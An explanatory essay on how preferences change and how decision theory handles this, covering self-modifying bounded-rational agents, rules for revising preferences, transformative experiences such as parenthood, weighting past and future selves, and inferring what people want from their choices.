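*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when agents fall slightly short of perfect maximisation in any of four ways. An agent may choose acts whose expected utility is up to ε below the best available. Its utility function may be wrong by up to ε at each step. Its probabilities for what it will observe next may be wrong by up to ε. Or it may discount the future too heavily, using a factor γ instead of the correct, larger factor γ\*.

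They then work out how much value, by the correct standard, the agent could be losing when it reaches step t. In the worst case, up to a constant factor, the losses are:

| Imperfection | Largest possible loss at step t | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | ε/γ^(t−1), up to a limit of 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at first, 10 from step 67 |
| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
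| Wrong probabilities | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | About 1.65 |
| Too much discounting | About (2(γ\*)^k − 1)/(1 − γ\*) | About 87 out of 100, if γ\* = 0.99 |

In the last row, k is the number of steps after which the agent gives a reward half its original weight. This approximation works when γ is close to 1.

Only the loss from imperfect choice grows with time. In the example it can grow tenfold about every 22 steps, until the agent gets nothing. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, so an agent that overlooks losses of up to ε at the start may overlook a loss as large as ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. The agent in the example could adopt a series of policies that do the right thing for 66 steps and the worst thing forever after. Measured from the start, the loss is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, which is less than the 0.01 it overlooks. An agent that could not modify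 itself and stayed within ε of the best choice in every situation would never face a loss of more than ε.

Agents with the other three imperfections can do badly, and the impatient one very badly, but modifying themselves doesn't make them worse. They maximise perfectly by their own mistaken standard, so they avoid any change that looks harmful by that standard. Tětek and colleagues also correct a detail in the earlier theorem, which holds with probability 1 rather than in every possible sequence of events.

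These are worst cases, and an actual agent might lose far less. The growing loss matters only to someone who cares about later steps for their own sake, because the loss never exceeds ε when discounted back to the start. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that could reason explicitly about its own imperfections would be more reluctant to modify itself.

### What carries over to people

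People can't choose a new utility function overnight. They change their preferences slowly, through practice, the company they keep or medicine, and often misjudge the result. Many also care what kind of person they are, so modification-independence fails. The theorems therefore don't predict that people will keep their preferences, or imply that they ought to.

The distinction between the three types of agent is still useful. The naive potential addict resembles the ignorant agent, because she expects to carry out her present plan whatever the drug does to her. The sophisticated potential addict resembles the realistic agent. A person who learns to be content with less, in order to be satisfied more often, looks hedonistic but may value contentment, in which case their present preferences support the change. We could find out by offering them a pill that would make them content while their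 children suffered, which a purely hedonistic person would take.

The music student is in some ways like an agent whose utility function changes as it learns. A realistic agent, which judges a change by the preferences it has beforehand, would try to stop learning in that position, but she tries to learn more. If she is rational, either her present utility function already assigns value to what she hopes to learn, or rational agents do not always judge a change by the preferences they have before it.

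Imperfect choice also has a human counterpart. Suppose a person of twenty gives each year 5% less weight than the year before. The year they turn sixty then counts about 13% as much as the present one. If they ignore losses smaller than 1, they may take up a habit that will cause a loss of 7 at sixty, because they now count it as a loss of only 0.9. They may do this even if they correctly predict what the habit will do to them. But the comparison is loose, since people can notice the change along the way, and friends can point it out. Tětek and colleagues exclude correction by outsiders from their model.

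### How far a change should spread

An agent that accepts a new preference may have to revise others to stay consistent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 1995 that the agent should make the smallest revision that accommodates the new preference. In the simplest version, the agent chooses the ranking that changes the fewest comparisons between options.

Ana originally ranked swimming first, cycling second and running third. If she comes to prefer running to cycling, she can switch those two. Moving running to the top would also unnecessarily reverse her preference for swimming over running. If she instead comes to prefer running to swimming, she could move running to the top or swimming to the bottom, and either move would reverse two of her preferences. Hansson settles such cases by letting the experience "loosen" some options, whose positions then change first. If Ana has just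 had a wonderful run, the experience loosens running, so running moves to the top and swimming stays ahead of cycling.

Strohmaier and Messerli report three reasons Till Grüne-Yanoff has given for caution about changing one's own preferences. Revising preferences takes mental effort, people may have worked hard to form the ones they have, and long-term plans need some stability. These reasons assume that preferences are real states of mind. If a preference were only a summary of what someone chooses, revising it would require no effort or sacrifice.

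Richard Bradley's rule, generalised conditioning, deals with degrees of desirability and belief in Jeffrey's framework. Suppose someone has a ticket for a concert that is equally likely to be jazz or classical. They value jazz at 2 and classical at 4, so the ticket is worth 3. If they come to value jazz at 8, the ticket is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 4 = 6. In general,

W(B) = Σ Q(Aᵢ | B) × W(B and Aᵢ)

where W and Q are the new desirabilities and probabilities, B is any proposition, and the Aᵢ are the alternatives about which the person has changed their mind. The rule also keeps fixed whatever the change did not concern. If a seat in the front row added 1 to the value of a jazz concert before, it still adds 1.

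This rule covers changes among options that the person already ranks. For someone who has not made up their mind, Bradley imagines a group of "avatars" who disagree, much like Wentworth's committee. One avatar might value a biology course at 10 and a sociology course at 5, and another might do the reverse. The person makes up their mind by dropping one of the avatars. Grüne-Yanoff objects that Bradley has no measure of how similar two sets of desirabilities are, so Bradley's rule does not always select the smallest change.

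### Whether to change at all

Hansson and Bradley explain how to adjust once a preference has changed, but not whether it should have changed. Strohmaier and Messerli try to answer that second question. They imagine two medical students, Doyle and Paris, who both prefer medicine to physics. A patient dies, which distresses them equally. Neither learns anything new, since they already knew that patients die. Doyle comes to prefer physics and switches to it, while Paris stays in medicine.

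Strohmaier and Messerli explain the difference by commitment, which is how firmly a person holds a preference, as distinct from how strong the preference is. A fickle lover may want someone desperately on Monday and somebody else on Wednesday. Most people only weakly prefer having $1,010 in the bank to having $1,000, but it would take something like a religious conversion to reverse that preference.

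In their model, an experience suggests a new preference and has a certain intensity. The person considers every consistent ranking that includes the new preference, and finds the one that requires giving up the smallest total commitment. They adopt it only if

intensity of the experience > total commitment to the preferences given up

The patient's death suggests, with an intensity of 7, preferring physics to medicine. Doyle's commitment to preferring medicine is 6, so he changes his preference, but Paris's is 8, so she keeps hers.

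Other preferences can prevent a change. Suppose Doyle also ranks biology between medicine and physics, with a commitment of 3 to preferring medicine to biology and 2 to preferring biology to physics. He can't put physics above medicine without giving up one of these preferences as well. The smallest total commitment he would have to give up is now 6 + 2 = 8, so he stays in medicine.

Strohmaier and Messerli intend the test partly as a standard of rationality. Someone who gave up medicine because of a paper cut would never finish a degree. But intensity alone seems a poor guide to whether a change is reasonable. A violent toothache during a lecture might be a more intense experience than the patient's death, but it would be a worse reason to leave medicine.

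The test is also hard to apply because it compares an experience with a commitment, so both must be measured on one scale, and that scale must be the same for Doyle and Paris if it is to explain why he changed and she didn't. If we assign Doyle a 6 only because he changed and Paris an 8 only because she didn't, we have explained nothing. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest measuring intensity by how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, but admit that measuring it independently of preference change would be a considerable challenge. They also describe a version with only high, medium and low levels, which needs less precise measurements, but we would still have to know whether a "medium" experience matches a "medium" commitment.

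Researchers could test the model if they had an independent measure of intensity. They could estimate a person's commitment from one experience and use that estimate to predict how the person responds to other experiences. If Paris kept a preference through an experience of intensity 7, she should also keep it through one of intensity 5 that suggests the same change.

People who acquire a taste or a habit on purpose seem likely to fail this test, because they usually change gradually, by running three times a week or listening to one quartet after another, rather than through one overwhelming experience. In the model, a hundred runs of intensity 5 would never overturn a commitment of 6, because each run is measured separately against the same commitment. The model could allow for acquired tastes if each run also weakened the commitment a little, but Strohmaier and Messerli leave open what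 makes commitments stronger or weaker.

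## Which preferences should decide a choice that will change them

Anne and John have always dreamed of starting a family. Now that they can, Anne would rather keep travelling the world with him. But she thinks that if she had a baby, she would probably come to prefer settling down with the child. Her present preferences therefore conflict with those she would probably have as a mother.

Anne must choose by some set of preferences, but her choice determines which set she will have. Unlike Gandhi, who could refuse the pill without hesitation because he hated what it would make him want, she has no objection to the preferences she would have as a mother. She also doesn't need to worry about abandoning a plan, as the potential addict does, because she expects to be content with either life once she is living it.

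### Whether Anne can know what she is choosing

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that Anne has another problem. In a 2014 book, Paul introduced the idea of a transformative experience, parts of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* traces to earlier work by David Lewis and Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, applies it to parenthood. The argument runs as follows:

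1. To choose rationally, a person must be able to give each relevant outcome at least a rough value.
2. People ordinarily decide whether to have a child by considering what it would be like for them to have one.
3. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of their own until they have one.
4. Someone who does not know what an experience is like cannot rationally give it even a rough value.
5. So nobody can rationally decide in the ordinary way whether to have a first child.

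The conclusion applies equally to people who decide against having children because they think they would not enjoy it.

Paul supports the third and fourth premises with a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the science of colour, but she learns what seeing red is like only when she leaves and sees something red. Until then, she can't tell whether it will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Paul thinks that people without children are in the same position about having a child, because looking after a nephew is too different to help, and descriptions help no more than they would in conveying the taste of Vegemite, a salty Australian spread, to someone who has never eaten anything like it.

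Decision theorists have rules for people who don't know the probabilities, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. These rules don't help Anne, because they still require her to know how good or bad the outcomes are. She also can't safely ignore the experience and decide on other grounds, such as money, because the value of the experience might be large enough to outweigh everything else.

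Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and they could not have learned this any other way. An experience is personally transformative if it changes someone's core preferences. Tasting Vegemite is usually only epistemically transformative. A former smoker who starts again already knows what smoking is like, but may still come to want very different things. Having a first child is usually transformative in both ways, and Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for such cases. The argument above depends only on Anne's ignorance. Even if she knew what motherhood was like, she would still have to decide which preferences to base her choice on.

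### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is that people can choose such an experience to discover what it is like. Someone who has never eaten durian, a strong-smelling fruit, can't know whether they will enjoy it, but they can know whether they want to find out. Anne could likewise ask whether she wants to discover what being a mother is like and who she would become.

However, it is not obvious that people should decide by the value of discovery. A person may be very curious about parenthood and still have good reason to think they would be miserable as a parent. Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson also see a tension in Paul's position, because Paul sets aside values that do not depend on what an experience feels like, and the value of discovery seems to be one of them. Paul also wants people to make these choices authentically, guided by what they have experienced or can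 imagine, but Anne's wish to find out what motherhood is like does not come from imagining it.

### What other people can tell her

The fourth premise is probably the weakest. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argued in 2015 that we can learn how good an experience is without learning what it is like. Anne could ask parents who once felt as she does now. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book published the following year, treats her ignorance as ordinary uncertainty about utility. If 40% of such parents value having children at 2 and 60% value it at 4, Anne can use the average:

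0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2

Paul replies that the available evidence is too coarse. Many studies suggest that parents with children at home are on average less satisfied with their lives than people without children. The results are mixed, though, and one study found that fathers were more satisfied but mothers were not. Such averages are weak evidence about Anne in particular. Paul also finds it bizarre to follow them regardless of one's own feelings, as Sally would if she had always believed that a child would make her happy but decided against having one only because the average parent is less happy.

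But Sally need not ignore her feelings, since her longing for a child is some evidence about which parents she would resemble. Paul is right that nobody has yet collected good data on this. The lack of data gives Sally reason to be unsure of her estimate, but it doesn't show that all estimates are equally bad.

Mathony and Messerli compared existing results for transformative and other experiences, and found that people mispredict their happiness about equally often in both cases. This counts against the idea that transformative experiences are especially hard to imagine, at least if forecasting happiness is a fair test of imagining an experience. People's forecasts may still be poor in both cases. According to the John Templeton Foundation, a research funder, Paul and a colleague are surveying expectant parents before and after the birth to see whether they feel they have learned something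 profound that only the experience could teach. Parents might well feel this even if they had correctly predicted how much they would value being parents.

Anne may not need to know the value of the experience. Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli proposed in 2018 that people score each option on several criteria and leave unknown scores blank. Suppose Anne gives a weight of 0.4 to what John wants, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to what having a child would be like, and splits one point between the two options on each criterion. John wants a child, so having one gets the full point on that criterion. The options are equal on money, so each gets half a point. Having a child then scores at least 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575, and not having one scores at most 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.425, however bad the experience is.

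Reuter and Messerli found that people often give the experience a small enough weight for this to work, and that parents' weights were similar to other people's. Chituc, Paul and Crockett object that people may play down the experience only because they can't evaluate it. The method also assumes that the experience can never count for more than its share of the points, but Paul thinks it might outweigh everything else.

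These replies make it plausible that Anne can estimate what motherhood would be worth to her, but they do not remove the conflict between her present and future preferences. The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) likewise argues that changes in what a person values pose a special problem for decision theory, while unfamiliar experiences do not.

### Letting present preferences decide

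Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2020 that changes in value are no problem either. Anne should maximise expected utility using her current beliefs and utilities, so she should keep travelling. If her future self would want the exact opposite of what she wants now, she should even try to thwart that self. One argument for this rule is that rationality is a matter of choosing good means to one's ends, and it makes no sense to pursue ends one has given up or not yet adopted.

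Present preferences can include concern for future ones. Someone who expects to want to retire and go fishing may start saving now because he wants his older self to be happy. If he also weighed his older self's preferences separately, he would count them twice. But another man might despise the idle fisherman he will become and save less to spite him, and Isaacs's rule gives him no reason not to.

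*L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) suggests that some cases favour present utilities, some favour future ones and some require both. Two of Pettigrew's examples illustrate the first two kinds of case. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do this now, but knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. It seems right for him to sign. Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but will probably hate it by then, so it seems silly for him to pay.

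Isaacs could explain both cases without giving weight to future preferences. Erik presumably wants to go on the rides only if he will enjoy them, just as people want cake tomorrow only if they will still want it then. Fernando wants to help people whether or not he goes on wanting to. So before Anne applies the rule, she should ask whether her wish to travel is like Erik's or Fernando's. If she wants to travel only while it is what she most enjoys, her present preferences may not count against having a child.

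The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions some evidence that people use their current values to estimate what a transformative choice is worth, so those values may already guide their decisions. It also notes that transformative experiences are hard to create in a laboratory.

### Being glad afterwards

Anne cannot settle the choice by asking which option she will be glad to have chosen. She would be glad to have had the child, but if she went on travelling, she would be glad of that too, because her preferences would not have changed.

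Pettigrew discusses a more worrying example, based on work by Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high risk of an aggressive cancer at around age forty. The virus will be gone in three months. If she conceives now, she will love the child she has and be glad that she didn't wait and have a different one. Clearly she should still wait, because her later gladness would be a result of conceiving now and doesn't give her a reason to do it.

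Some people will regret a choice whichever option they take. Cheragh has a novel in mind that would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise her standards above anything in the book. She will regret writing the novel if she does, and will regret not writing it otherwise.

### Letting second-order preferences decide

Ullmann-Margalit's 2006 paper on big decisions suggests that Anne should consult her second-order preferences, her preferences about which preferences to have. She would ask whether she would rather be someone who prefers travelling or someone who prefers family life, instead of whether she would rather travel or have a child. If she would rather be someone who prefers family life, she should have the child.

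This rule has an advantage over Isaacs's when people are dissatisfied with their own tastes. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, cares only about serious things and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time. But he would like to be a little more frivolous, like his friend Gail. His second-order preference gives him a reason to spend more time with her, so that he gradually picks up her tastes.

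But second-order preferences can change too. Anne may now be happy that she prefers travelling, and as a mother she may be equally happy that she prefers family life. She would then need a third-order preference to decide between her second-order ones, and this might also change. Few people have preferences above the third order.

It is also unclear why second-order preferences should take priority. Someone who enjoys reality television but wishes they preferred Handel could try to change their taste, or could decide that the wish was snobbery and drop it. Pettigrew sees no general reason to favour the first response. Following a second-order preference may not make people happier either. Anne might always have wanted to be the sort of woman who loves family life, and then find motherhood exhausting and pointless.

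### Taking an average

Pettigrew's own rule treats Anne as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. Her present self makes the decision, but on behalf of all of them. The members have different utilities, so she takes a weighted average:

U(outcome) = Σ (weight of each self) × (that self's utility for the outcome)

The weights add up to 1. Only utilities need averaging, because Anne's present beliefs should already reflect what she learned in the past and what she expects to learn.

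Suppose the weights and utilities are:

| Self | Weight | Settling down | Travelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past Anne, who dreamed of a family | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Present Anne | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Anne as a mother | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |

The averages are

settling down: 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.4

travelling: 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.6

so Anne should travel. But she may be unsure what kind of mother she would be. If half of the future weight goes to a mother who values settling down at 5, its average is

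0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.15 × 5 = 1.85

and Anne should have the child, provided that both mothers value travelling at 1.

These sums include the mother's opinion of travelling, although Anne will never be a mother if she travels. In Pettigrew's full version, only the selves who would exist if Anne chose an option count towards that option's average. If she kept travelling, her future self would presumably still value travelling at 2. The average for travelling would then be 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.9, just above 1.85. So the answer can depend on whether we count the opinions of people Anne would never become.

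### Putting the selves on one scale

The averages make sense only if a utility of 2 means the same for Anne now as it would for her as a mother. Since a utility function has no natural unit or zero, we could double both of the first mother's utilities, or add 2 to each, without changing the preferences they represent. Either change would make settling down worth 4 to her and raise its average from 1.4 to 2.0, above the 1.9 for travelling.

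Economists have difficulty comparing the utilities of different people, and in 2015 R. A. Briggs raised the same problem for the selves of a single person. Isaacs makes a similar objection to averaging the reports of different parents.

One remedy is to set everybody's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. But then someone could make a lemon ice cream more valuable to themselves by imagining worse and worse tortures, since each would become the new zero and raise every outcome between it and the best. Another remedy is to look for something that the change doesn't affect. Perhaps Anne gains as much from having chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla after the birth as she did before. This would fix the unit but not the zero, so we could still add 2 to all of Anne's utilities as a mother and reverse the decision.

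To put a person's present and future values on a common scale, Pettigrew compares a change over time with a difference at one time. Anne might judge that becoming a mother would raise the value she puts on family life by the same amount as the difference between the values she now puts on a year in Japan and a year at home. Two suitable judgements of this kind would fix the unit and the zero of her future scale relative to her present one.

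Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable to ask of people. But Anne has to make the judgements before she has been a mother, and Paul would deny that she can. She might rely on parents who remember how they felt before having children, although people often remember past feelings badly. The solution explains what it would mean for two selves to share a scale, but the resulting numbers may be very uncertain, and in Anne's case a small error could change the answer.

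### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew thinks rationality places few limits on the weights, but offers some guidance based on Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. Parfit argued that how closely we are connected to our past and future selves often matters, not merely that they are the same person as us. Anne might give more weight to selves who share her memories and beliefs, or have similar values. She might also owe something to a past self who made sacrifices for her, such as by saving up for a family.

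Giving less weight to selves with very different values limits the influence of extreme selves. The more strongly the retired Fernando objects to giving money away, the less his objection counts. By the same reasoning, the mother who values settling down at 5 should get less weight than the one who values it at 2. If we move 0.1 of the enthusiastic mother's weight to Anne's present self, settling down scores 1.45 and travelling scores 1.7, so travelling wins even by the simpler sums.

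The choice of weights can therefore decide the outcome. Pettigrew imagines Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. The conservation job is worth 5 to her, now and always. The police job is worth 3 to her now, but police work tends to make people value conformity more, and it would eventually be worth 10. Suppose she ignores her past selves and divides the weight between her present and future selves. She should then join the police if her present self gets less than 5/7 of the weight, and choose conservation if it gets more. If she could pick the weight after doing this calculation, she could justify either career. She can use the rule to decide only if she has an independent reason for a particular weight.

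Another worry is that the rule favours learning to like whatever one has. Suppose someone in an oppressive society can't change it, but could come to approve of it. If nothing else is at stake, coming to approve raises the average as long as their future self has any weight. A low weight only makes them less willing to give up other things for that approval, such as a chance to make the society less oppressive. Isaacs's rule avoids this result for anyone who now hates the idea of approving of oppression.

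### When the weights move

If Anne always gives the most weight to her present self, the weights she gives her different selves change over time. She can then be exploited in much the same way as Ben, who paid to exchange his pictures. Suppose Aneri joins the police and, as a recruit, pays a small fee to reserve a posting with some autonomy. Years later, when she values conformity more, she pays again to exchange it for a less autonomous posting that she could have had for nothing. Isaacs's rule can lead to the same loss, because it amounts to giving the present self all the weight.

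Aneri could avoid the loss by giving each self a fixed weight for life. Pettigrew thinks the only principled way to do this is to weight them equally. But then her decisions today would depend as much on a self fifty years away, with whom she may share few memories or values, as on what she cares about now. They would also depend more on her capacity to become content with anything.

Pettigrew would rather accept exploitability and deny that it is irrational, arguing from a comparison with beliefs. If someone's probabilities are inconsistent, a bookmaker can offer them bets that together guarantee a loss. That alone doesn't prove much, since they may never meet such a bookmaker. Their probabilities are irrational because other probabilities would serve them better on average, over all the bets they might face. We can say this because the winnings are worth the same to them throughout. Aneri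 has no such common standard. If she had preferred less autonomy from the start, she would have saved both fees, but as a recruit she would have chosen postings that she now considers worse.

This is a good reply to the charge that her preferences are irrational, but it doesn't follow that she should pay both fees. If she can foresee the second exchange, she can plan around it, as any sophisticated chooser would, by turning down the first.

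### When every choice changes the chooser a little

Anne knows that she faces a big decision. But values can also change gradually, as Pettigrew (2021) points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, and the choices that change them may look trivial. Many of these effects will fade, as they did when people chose between snacks, and can safely be ignored, but effects that build up are harder to deal with.

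Suppose Dan's employer offers him a bonus worth 11 to him for giving up one evening a week with his friends. Later it will make the same offer for a second evening, and then for a third. By Dan's present preferences, the first evening is worth 10, the second 13 and the third 16, because each evening matters more to him when he has fewer left. But each one he gives up makes him care less about his friends, so when each offer arrives, the evening he would give up is worth only 10 to him.

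If Dan judges each offer separately by his preferences at the time, he will accept all three and gain 1 each time. But by the preferences he started with, he will have given up 39 for 33. If he looks ahead, his present preferences give him reason to refuse even the first offer, unless he can resolve to stop after one evening and stick to it.

His second-order preferences might protect him if he does not want to become someone who cares little about his friends. But giving up a single evening hardly seems to make him such a person, so he may not think to consult those preferences. They may also weaken with each evening he gives up.

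With Pettigrew's rule, the result depends on the weights. By Dan's present preferences, accepting all three offers is worth −6. Suppose that his later self would value each lost evening at 10, and so would value the whole arrangement at +3. If his present self has weight w and his later self has the rest, accepting everything scores

−6w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 9w

and refusing everything scores 0. He should accept if w is less than a third. If he considers one offer at a time, however, the self who has just accepted is always very closely connected to the one who is deciding, and both think the exchange worthwhile. He never has to weigh the man who began against the man he ends up as.

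All three rules can therefore lead Dan to give up all his evenings if he applies them one offer at a time. To apply them to the whole series, he must predict how each evening will change him, and people tend to underestimate such changes. If Dan underestimates them, he will expect to turn down the second offer because he still values that evening at 13. He will then see no harm in accepting the first.

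## Finding out what a person wants when the wants move

Each time Dan accepted an offer, he showed what one evening with his friends was worth to him at that moment. An observer who knew only that he had accepted all three offers would mistakenly add up these valuations, which he held at different times, and conclude that three evenings were worth less to him than three bonuses. By the preferences he started with, that conclusion is false.

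Anyone who advises people, judges a policy or builds a machine that serves people has to find out what people want, usually from what they do and say. If choosing changes what they want, that evidence shows what they used to want, and collecting more of it may change their wants again.

### When the question changes the answer

Suppose swimming is worth 2 to Ana and cycling 1.8, and an observer tests which she prefers by offering her a choice between them this week. Under the logit rule with τ = 1, she has a 45% chance of cycling. If she cycles, cycling becomes worth 2.4 to her and is now her favourite. The observer concludes that she prefers cycling, which is now true, but only because of the test. Repeating the test does not average out the error as it would for an ordinary noisy measurement, because she now has about a 60% chance of cycling again.

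An observer could ask a person what she wants instead of watching what she chooses. But *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that people may not report their preferences honestly, and that the wording of a question can affect the answer. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a 1990 experiment in which students valued a coffee mug. Some chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation was $3.12. Others were given a mug and said at what prices they would sell it, and their median valuation was $7.12. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with money.

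People may often construct a preference when somebody asks for it, instead of recalling one they already had. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, illustrates this with a joke about a baseball umpire who thinks pitches are nothing until he calls them. Hill argues that constructing preferences is not irrational in general, though it can be, as when someone prefers a treatment that cures 80% of patients to one that fails to cure 20%.

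The problem gets worse when the observer also acts on what it learns. A recommender system, for example, picks songs or videos based on what people clicked before. Franklin and colleagues note that behaviour and preferences affect each other. The recommendations can therefore change what people click, the clicks can change what they like, and the system then learns from the new clicks.

### One act and two opposite aims

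Even an observer who could watch without disturbing anything would face another difficulty, which *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) illustrates with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let her opponent beat it, but he has been betting very confidently. She can fold or call, and calling ends the hand and pays the winner. She calls and wins.

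She may have wanted the money. Suppose that, compared with folding, winning is worth 1 to her and losing is worth −1, and that she works out from the cards that she has a 95% chance of winning. Calling is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Or she may have been attracted to her opponent and wanted to flatter him by letting him win. If losing is then worth 1 and winning −1, and she judges from his confidence that she has only a 20% chance of winning, calling is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Her call alone therefore doesn't show whether she wanted to win and judged her odds correctly or wanted to lose and misjudged them.

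If she knows his cards and calls with the better hand, we can conclude that she wants the money only if we assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows. A player who wanted to lose, and who always picked the worst means to her ends, would make the same call.

To state this generally, let R be what a person wants and π what they would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann call the rule that leads from one to the other a planner, p, so that

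p(R) = π

The planner, p, contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the person's behaviour, π, but not p, and is trying to find R, what the person wants. The behaviour cannot rule out any R, because one possible planner produces π regardless of what the person wants. A helper who has to act without knowing R has no safe option either, because for any action there is some R by which it falls short of the best available result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

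When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory, and show that this preference does not settle what a person wants. If a planner p and a set of wants R fit a person's behaviour, so do a planner that does the opposite of p and a set of wants that is the opposite of R. The reversed pair takes hardly any more code to describe, because it only adds two minus signs.

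Some absurd theories may be simpler than the sensible one. One such theory is that a person wants only to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly. A realistic theory has to include the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. This claim is less secure than Armstrong and Mindermann's result about reversed aims. They argue for the simplicity claim but do not prove it, and their measure of simplicity, program length, depends on the programming language.

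More data would not solve this problem, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, including after any series of earlier choices. The argument therefore applies to people whose choices change them. When the pool reopens and Ana goes cycling, she may have come to prefer cycling, or she may still prefer swimming and be cycling out of habit. If both theories imply the same behaviour forever, no record of her outings can show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about people who buy something after seeing a manipulative advertisement. We can say that the advertisement gave them a new preference, or that it made them act against the one they have.

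### What modest assumptions can do

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, and hope that a few modest assumptions, together with enough data, would let us work out what a person wants.

One such assumption is that people seldom act against their own aims when a choice is simple and they know the facts. If we offer Alice £10 or nothing, with nobody there to impress, and she takes the £10, we can reject the theory that she wants to be poor but chooses badly. Behaviour alone cannot prove the assumption, but few people would seriously doubt it.

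A stronger assumption is that people make good use of limited time and thought, as in the resource-rational analysis of Lieder and Griffiths. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends this assumption to narrow down which mistakes people are likely to make. If it holds, mistakes should be more common when thinking takes more time or effort. If Ana cycles only when she is rushed and swims when she has time to think, she is probably cycling out of habit. If she still cycles after thinking it over carefully, her tastes have probably changed. The test is imperfect, because the snack experiments suggest that thinking hard about a choice can change how much people like the options.

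A researcher could also try to learn people's biases from data along with their preferences, as Rohin Shah and colleagues did in 2019. Carroll and colleagues think this looks difficult even under the favourable assumptions of that study. A wrong assumption can also make an observer confident of the wrong answer, and for someone like Ana we need the usual assumption about how she makes mistakes, plus one about F, the rule by which her choices change her.

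### The rational agent inside

Many economists assume that people have consistent underlying preferences but that errors of reasoning prevent them from acting on them. The economist should then work out what a person would have chosen without the errors, and judge policies by how well they satisfy those underlying preferences. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They find it, for example, in the work of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

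Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about medical risks. In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed that the doctor should fit a model to those answers in which people misjudge probabilities and give losses extra weight. The doctor would then remove both distortions and choose the treatment with the highest expected utility.

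Infante and colleagues object that this assumes a rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell that interferes with its choices. Psychology describes the shell, but these economists do not explain how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. With the mugs, a higher valuation by people who have one seems irrational, but this does not tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. (If having a mug makes people fond of it, neither is a mistake, and the two groups simply have different preferences.)

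They also imagine a man called SuperReasoner, who has perfect intelligence, memory, information and self-control but is otherwise just like Joe. Joe is more likely to take the cream cake when it is at the front of the cafeteria counter. It is hard to see why SuperReasoner would be different. If the cake catches his eye and he fancies it, he has made no error of reasoning.

The objection does not apply to every case. Some energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that these are mistakes, because nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. The choice between an apple and a Mars bar has no such agreed standard.

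*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is reasoning well, from structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together. If purification requires only structural rationality, an economist can ask which consistent preferences would best fit a person without supposing that anyone inside them already has those preferences. But several consistent sets may fit equally well. Structural rationality also gives us no reason to correct the preferences of someone like Ana, which fit together both before and after they change.

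### Counting only the choices that agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Bernheim and Rangel developed a version of behavioural welfare economics that relies less on hidden preferences. They rank x above y for a person only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Where choices conflict, they rank neither option above the other. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", such as the order of items on a menu, which may affect a choice but which a planner would not count as relevant.

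The resulting ranking cannot contain a cycle. Suppose it put a above b, b above c and c above a. Faced with all three, the person could not choose b because a is available, c because b is, or a because c is, yet they must choose one. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other ranking makes finer distinctions without sometimes contradicting what people choose.

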